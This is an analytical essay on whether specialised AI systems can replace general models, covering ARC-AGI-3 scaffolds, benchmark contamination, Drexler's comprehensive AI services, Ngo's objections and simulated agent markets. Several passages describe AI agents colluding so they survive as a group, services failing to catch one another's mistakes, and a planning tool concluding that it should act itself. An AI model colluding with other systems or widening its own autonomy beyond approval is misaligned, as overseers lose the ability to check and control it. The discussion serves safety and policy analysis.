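A scaffold that people build for a particular game may not help with others. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-crafted scaffold and zero on an unfamiliar one. By contrast, Astra's score with the Provider Adapter came from games that OpenAI had not seen in advance, at least officially, so the memory features seem to help with new games in general.

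Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't call it AGI, because the games are small and have fixed goals and no randomness. They test how well a system copes with a new world, but are less useful for judging how it would cope with one that keeps changing unpredictably.

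### Problems with the scores

Companies sometimes publish comparisons of systems tested under different conditions. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's score of 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra was tested with the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard scaffold. When both use the Standard scaffold, Astra still leads by 62.7 per cent to 7.8 per cent.

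OpenAI complained about the Standard scaffold in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's own memory settings, nearly five times the official 7.8 per cent. OpenAI reported only a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

Contamination, where a model's training data contain the test tasks or very similar ones, is harder to rule out. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour names in its reasoning, although their prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. They couldn't tell whether the material was included deliberately or how much it raised the score.

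One test suggests that such familiarity can matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a collection of puzzle games that its creator, Guanghan Ning, has never published. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of one conventional game before making any move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 at a game with an unusual combination of rules. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

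*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) separates training for one benchmark from training for general use, but a company can train a general model on thousands of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, which blurs the distinction between general and specialised systems. Such a model is still general, since it can also write software and translate poetry, but its breadth would explain less of its puzzle score than it appears to.

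### What separates the two groups

| Task | Who leads | Data for the task | Checking an answer | What stays fixed | Overlap with other text and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Specialists | Unlimited, from self-play | Quick | All the rules | Small |
| Protein structure | Specialists | Over 200,000 measured structures | Slow, by experiment | Physics | Small |
| Weather | Specialists | Decades of records | Within days | Physics, but the climate drifts | Small |
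| Programming contests | General models | Many past problems | Quick | Format only | Large |
| Olympiad mathematics | Roughly level in 2025 | Many past problems | Quick only in Lean | Format only | Large |
| ARC-AGI-2 | General models | About 1,000 tasks | Partial, against the examples | Format only | Moderate |

Answers are easy to check in both chess and programming, so easy checking doesn't explain why specialised systems lead in chess but not in programming. Both kinds of system benefit from it. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if it provides checkable feedback and their training text covers the relevant knowledge. Chess easily meets the first condition and arguably the second, since there are many books about it. Specialised systems are still far ahead because text about chess is a poor substitute for practice at evaluating positions.

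The amount of training data limits specialised systems but doesn't distinguish them from general ones. ARC-AGI-2 has few real tasks, so a specialised system has little to learn from. Nguyen and Trinh tried to make up for this with 95,993 artificial tasks based on 12,000 rules, but none of the networks they trained on these tasks did better than the one trained only on real tasks.

A task's stability and its overlap with other tasks fit the pattern better. In chess, one way of evaluating positions works for every game, so training can keep refining it. Each new programming problem may need a different idea, possibly from another field. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for concentrating resources on one task suits chess and protein structure prediction, where learning about other things helps little. It suits programming less well, because a model that has learned mathematics and can read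 instructions carefully already has much of what it needs.

Six well-known tasks are too few to establish a rule, and commercial incentives may explain part of the pattern. Companies have put enormous effort into making general models good at programming, which customers pay for, and at mathematics, which brings research prestige. They have had almost no reason to do the same for chess. If one of them tried, the gap in chess might shrink considerably, even though the task would be the same.

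### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helps for a while, but that methods based on search and learning overtake these programs as computation becomes cheaper. People often cite the essay as a reason to expect general models to replace specialised ones.

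Sutton's own examples don't support that conclusion, because they include chess and Go programs, which are highly specialised. His "general methods" are general ways of producing solvers, and the solvers themselves can be narrow. AlphaZero's training method, for example, produced a separate solver for each game.

The lesson holds up well as a claim about hand-written knowledge. Stockfish's developers had spent years refining rules for judging positions, and in February 2024 they released the first version that left this judgement entirely to a neural network. This made Stockfish less dependent on human knowledge but no less specialised. The success of o3 without the IOI procedure is also consistent with the lesson. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning open-source entry for ARC-AGI-3 that was built on a general language model and scored best with all its extra machinery switched off.

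Hand-built methods can still be valuable for a time, as Sutton acknowledged. Nguyen and Trinh's procedure accounted for most of Qwen3.8-27B's improvement. The search scaffold scored 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, almost 19 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, but within seven months OpenAI reported 95 per cent for Astra. Anyone who needs the best result now may reasonably build a scaffold, even if the next model makes it unnecessary.

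Weather forecasting is a less clear case. Learned models beat physics-based ones on most measures, but they train on historical records that a physics-based model helped to complete, and they usually start each forecast from conditions that such a model has estimated. Some of the human knowledge of the atmosphere that was once written into the program is therefore now supplied through the data.

The bitter lesson doesn't establish whether breadth itself improves performance. With more computation, a general model could become as good at chess as Stockfish if its developers trained it on billions of chess positions. But that would be a specialist's training, and the model's knowledge of law, biology and French might contribute nothing to its chess.

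## Whether many specialised systems together can replace a general one

Someone who needs chess moves, weather forecasts and protein structures gets better answers today from three specialised systems than from one general model. With enough such systems, people might cover every task they care about without needing a general model. The engineer Eric Drexler has worked out this idea in the most detail.

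### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. One of his examples is a translation system, which might translate better if it had extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. But he argues that if training rewards both quality and efficiency, the system will use that knowledge only to translate. A superhuman translator could therefore have very broad knowledge and still be a specialised solution.

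No fixed list of services can cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. One service works out what the hospital wants and asks about anything unclear, others design, train and test a predictor, and another monitors it in use. The finished predictor only predicts missed appointments. Drexler assumes that AI will eventually automate all human tasks, so he expects it to take over these development tasks gradually. He calls a collection that can supply almost any service on request *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS.

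Drexler thinks nobody needs the single agent that many writers on AI risk had imagined, one that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. He argues that any technique that would let it improve itself would also help developers build better services, and would do so sooner. Once people can order new services, the agent would add little. Separating development from use also lets developers test a stable product before they release it and pool the experience of many copies, as when a company trains its self-driving cars on what the whole fleet has encountered.

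Drexler's model moves general intelligence from the solver to the process that builds solvers, much as the general intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to IBM's engineers. A collection that can build a solver for an unfamiliar task can reach goals that nobody built it for, and Drexler himself equates general intelligence with the ability to develop general capabilities. If he is right, the necessity reading is false of each solver but may still be true of the whole collection.

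A collection of specialised services can adapt to change by replacing its services, even if each service stays fixed. This works when tasks change slowly. If developers need a week to release a new version and the task changes once a month, the service is out of date about a quarter of the time. If the task changes every week, the service is nearly always out of date, and one that could adapt during use would do better.

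### Tasks that are hard to divide

Richard Ngo objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many tasks don't split into separate parts. His example was writing the critique itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations, reading and background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could form it and pass it to another that wrote essays. Ngo accepts that a general system may have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each one does, because training often finds better ways to divide the work than people do.

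Drexler can cite software engineering, where teams routinely build complex services out of simpler ones, some of which only coordinate the others. He also allows developers to train a service as a single opaque network, provided its overall task is bounded. But this still leaves Ngo's objection that powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

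Programming contests give Ngo some support. OpenAI's researchers had divided the task sensibly in o1-ioi's hand-written procedure, but o3 soon did better without it.

Long-term planning is a harder case for Drexler. Running a company for years involves choosing which services to use, combining their results and noticing when the plan has stopped working. Ngo argues that a service that did all this would need to understand the world broadly and pursue its goal over a very long time, so it might be as dangerous as the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler's answer is to divide planning too, with some services proposing options, others estimating their costs and risks, and people choosing among them. Ngo anticipated this kind of reply and concluded that the real disagreement is about how well divided planning would perform. Nobody has tested that on anything as long and varied as running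 a company.

### The cost of starting from scratch

Ngo also pointed out that people reuse most of the same mental abilities across tasks, so it may be more efficient to combine services that need similar abilities. Foundation models have made this objection much stronger. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would train a new model for each task, which is extremely wasteful when training is expensive.

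Barnett used invented figures to show why. In the example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

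The real proportions are uncertain, but general training is cheaper whenever tasks have enough in common and developers want many of them. Barnett still expects specialised systems, because smaller models cost less to run. A company might compress a general model it has adapted to translation, but keep the full breadth of one that does a chief executive's job.

Drexler reassessed his model in the same year. He thought it still described AI development well, but admitted he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that one general technology could provide many different services. He concluded that general capabilities make it easier to specialise. He also accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single broad system would be too complex, and conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he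 had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were safer or more valuable than equally capable groups of task-focused ones.

This keeps the specialised services but changes what they show about whether general intelligence is needed. A translator that developers make by adapting and compressing a general model may be a specialised solution, but the cheapest way to build it used a general one. The hospital's predictor might never have needed general intelligence, but its developers may use a general model anyway because somebody has already paid for it.

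### Acting and advising

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems allowed to act and learn will outcompete those that only advise people. One reason is speed. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Human checks also become less useful as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

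His other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources than one that can't make these choices. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best adviser. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. In Lange and Sprekeler's experiments, some lifetimes were too short for such learning to be worthwhile.

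Branwen's argument is mainly about autonomy, and a system can be autonomous without being general. A program that trades shares without human approval, for example, is both an agent and a specialised solution. Drexler's services include task-focused agents, so the argument is a stronger objection to plans that keep a person in charge of every action than to Drexler's. Autonomy could still lead to breadth, because a system that manages its own data, tools and experiments needs knowledge beyond its original task.

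### A market of language-model agents

Two studies from June 2026 simulated groups of specialists and generalists. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents compete for the right to act. Each agent is a language model with a fixed bid, some money, and instructions about when to step in and what to do. At each step, the agents whose conditions for stepping in are met compete, and the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Any reward for the result goes to the agent that just acted.

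Suppose a planner bids 3 and acts first, then an executor bids 5 and finishes the task for a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 2. The executor pays 5 and receives 10, so it gains 5. Agents therefore profit by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over. They also pay a periodic rent. Variations on rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones replace those that run out of money.

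One experiment used questions about company accounts. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as a search of official filings. The researchers added a generalist with all four tools and ran the market for 30 training tasks. The generalist briefly multiplied around tasks 11 and 12 but shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in filings and web searches each grew to roughly five to eight agents. Qi and colleagues think this happened because each specialist's instructions became more precise about its own typical mistakes, while the generalist's instructions accumulated warnings about everything.

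This is weak evidence that specialists beat generalists, because it comes from one set of tasks and the researchers report no repeat of the test. More importantly, all the agents ran on the same fixed language model. The "specialists" were one general model with different instructions and permissions, so the result supports dividing work among roles but doesn't show that narrow systems could fill those roles.

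The evidence that the market outperforms a single agent is also mixed. On competition mathematics, a market of agents that could write only short passages averaged 43.9 per cent and reached 57.0 in its best run, while one unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9. On the accounting questions, the market averaged 52.5 per cent and a single agent with all the tools scored 45, a difference of one and a half questions on a test of 20.

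In another experiment, on scientific research problems, the market became partly less specialised. Nine of the 11 successes during training came through the descendants of one agent whose job was to carry out derivations. Their instructions gradually came to include checks that separate verifiers had performed. One early success took ten steps and used all five roles, whereas a later one took three steps, although verifiers were still available. Another late success took ten steps, so the trend wasn't uniform. Still, it fits Ngo's suggestion that combining related abilities in one place can be more efficient.

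### Groups of simple optimisers

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler agents, which were ordinary numerical search procedures. Groups of two to 16 agents shared 32 variables and searched for values that gave the group a high score. Each agent could consider its own variables and those of the agents it was linked to. The study compared 18 patterns of links on 30 mathematical tasks, in about 1.7 million trials.

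In this study, a generalist is an agent that can interpret many of the other agents, and a specialist can interpret few. The table gives the estimated effects on the group's score, in standard deviations.

| What makes the task difficult | More links between agents | Links spread more evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Generating new solutions | +0.87 | +0.77 |
| Choosing among options | +0.97 | +1.10 |
| Coordinating decisions | +1.60 | +1.84 |
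| Negotiating between competing aims | −0.55 | −0.68 |

Groups of generalists did better at generating, choosing and coordinating, while groups of specialists with a few generalist mediators did better at negotiating. Meluso and colleagues suggest that a group with competing aims may settle on a poor compromise too early when all its members understand one another. These effect sizes warrant some caution, because each also includes the effect of that kind of difficulty on the score. The links had very little effect when averaged over all tasks.

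Whether specialists or generalists did better depended on how far each agent could search. In groups of eight, when each agent could search up to 10 per cent of a variable's range in either direction at each step, unlinked specialists scored 0.956 and fully linked generalists 0.896. When the limit was 0.1 per cent, the specialists scored 0.628 and the generalists 0.674. Information about other agents' variables helps an agent find the right direction in a small search area, but gives it too many combinations to try in a large one.

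These agents never faced a new type of task, and "generalist" here does not mean a system that can do many things. The study is more useful for deciding how to connect services. Its coordination results suggest that services whose work must fit together need to understand a good deal about one another. This gives some support to Ngo's view that combining services is a demanding task in itself.

### Alignment if specialists suffice

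Alignment would be easier in some ways if specialised systems were enough. A translation system that handles one text at a time has no use for money or for preventing people from switching it off. Developers can test it thoroughly and have separate services criticise one another's work. Drexler argues that such services could not easily collude if they had different knowledge and roles and kept no memory of earlier interactions.

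Some people therefore propose to build only limited systems. In the 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold would be acceptable because it is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would allow systems that combine two of the three, under stricter rules. He would enforce the limit partly by capping the computation that companies use to train and run AI. His proposal is looser than a ban on general systems, since a general model that only gave advice could be legal. Computation is also a poor measure of breadth, because a specialised weather model could use more of it than a small general model.

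Specialised systems can still do great harm if people misuse them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed the scoring in a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and that the program then generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. It did this without goals of its own or general intelligence. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler expected irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people to be the dominant threat.

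Services that are harmless individually can also do harm together. Branwen mentions navigation apps, which can make traffic worse for everyone by giving each driver the route that looks fastest. In Qi and colleagues' market, bankruptcy eliminates a single agent that bids more than its work is worth, but their analysis shows that colluding agents can survive if they don't lose money as a group. If many services come from one general model, they may also share its faults, so one may miss another's mistakes.

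The system that builds services is a more serious problem. It has to understand almost any request and produce a system that satisfies it, so a hidden flaw in its aims could affect everything it makes. Drexler would also divide this work among bounded services and have people guide the development of anything that acts in the world. That might work, but it again assumes that tasks can be divided, which Ngo questioned.

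Even a system built only to make plans may end up carrying them out. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking such a system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The system is itself one of those resources, and probably an unusually effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act. This risk applies to services that plan towards broad goals but hardly to a translation system, and someone still has to approve the plan.

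### Competition and changing tasks

Companies have strong reasons to move beyond limited systems. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, AI laboratories are making their systems more agent-like because it makes business sense and users want it. Ngo expects similar pressure on a company that buys strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either AI, the company has little reason to keep a person in the role, and the separate services start to work as one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising profit. He reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

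*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates how much an economy would lose by limiting AI. It compares a "Tool World", where narrow systems make people more productive, with an "Agent World", where general, autonomous systems can replace workers and researchers. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. It ended up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's on average, though a steady lead of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as large. Much of the average therefore comes from a minority of simulations with explosive growth.

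The result depends heavily on how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He assumes that the number of people limits growth in Tool World and that the safety problems have been solved in Agent World. The model also has no world of narrow systems that work autonomously and build more narrow systems, which is closer to what Drexler describes. So the model shows why a government might be reluctant to keep people in every job, but not how much the government would lose by insisting that each system be narrow.

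Companies restricted to narrow services face more pressure to adopt a general model when their tasks change. They have to wait for a new service, while competitors that use a general model may only have to write new instructions. The restriction would also be hard to enforce if most narrow services were general models with restrictive instructions, because removing the instructions would make the services general again.

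Ngo doubts that governments could coordinate well enough to prevent unbounded agents indefinitely. Drexler is more hopeful, because AI services could help with monitoring and coordination if governments had the political will. A restriction would probably be easiest to maintain in areas such as weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, where specialised systems already lead and companies would lose little by complying. It would be much harder in programming, where general models lead.
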